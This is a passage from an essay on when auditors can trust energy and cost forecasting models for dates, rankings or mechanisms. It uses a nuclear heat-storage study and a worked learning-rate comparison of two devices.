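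Their example is a study of nuclear reactors that can store heat. The model's solution included these reactors along with more solar power, and the researchers looked at the hourly results to find out why. The plant stores heat during the day, when solar power is cheap, and runs an oversized turbine when demand is high. This reduces the need for batteries.

Elder and colleagues recommend that, before accepting an explanation, modellers try to show that it comes from a bug, their own inputs, the way the model represents the system, or something with no counterpart in the real world. Modellers should also try to justify a different explanation. This is good advice, and it makes better use of a model's parts than a single projected number does. But the nuclear explanation still depends on a guess about battery costs, because heat storage has an advantage only while batteries are expensive. An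 investor who knows the mechanism also still doesn't know how large the effect will be. Elder and colleagues accept that decision-makers often need quick, direct recommendations, and they know of no study, including their own, that follows all their principles.

### Conditions for each use

An auditor can use a model for one purpose and reject it for another. The conditions below are stricter for relying on a date from the model than for relying on a ranking or a mechanism.

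A model used to estimate a date or a cost should get most of the spread in its result from measured or fitted inputs, or from guesses of a kind that forecasters have made before, with ranges as wide as their past errors. Every equation that the auditor can't rule out should also give an answer inside the published range. titotal's six curves gave dates from 2026 to never, so they failed this test for a single date, though they showed that an early one was possible.

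If a model is used to rank options, the same option should come first when all the parameters vary together, under rival equations, and with each expert's values taken separately. A ranking can be right even when the cost forecasts are badly wrong, because some errors affect every option. Suppose device X costs $1,000 and has a learning rate of 20%, and device Y costs $800 and has a rate of 10%. If production of both rises tenfold, X costs $477 and Y costs $564. If it rises a hundredfold, X costs $227 and Y costs $397. X is cheaper whenever production rises more than about fourfold, so the growth guess hardly matters above that level. The learning rates matter more, since after a hundredfold rise X costs more than Y if X's rate is below 13%.

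A mechanism should be explained so that someone who has never seen the model can follow and test it. The explanation should still hold after checks for whether a bug, an input or an equation produced the result. It should also state any number it depends on, such as the battery price at which heat storage stops being profitable.

The auditor should set the model aside if its code doesn't match its description and nobody can fix the mismatch in time, or if one weakly supported guess reverses the answer and no study could improve that guess before the decision. The company can then look for a choice that works either way, such as a smaller plant that it can expand later. If there isn't one, it still has to choose, and refusing to build also relies on a guess about the learning rate. A board that rejects the plant because nobody can know the learning rate is acting as if the chance of a high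 one were below 29%.
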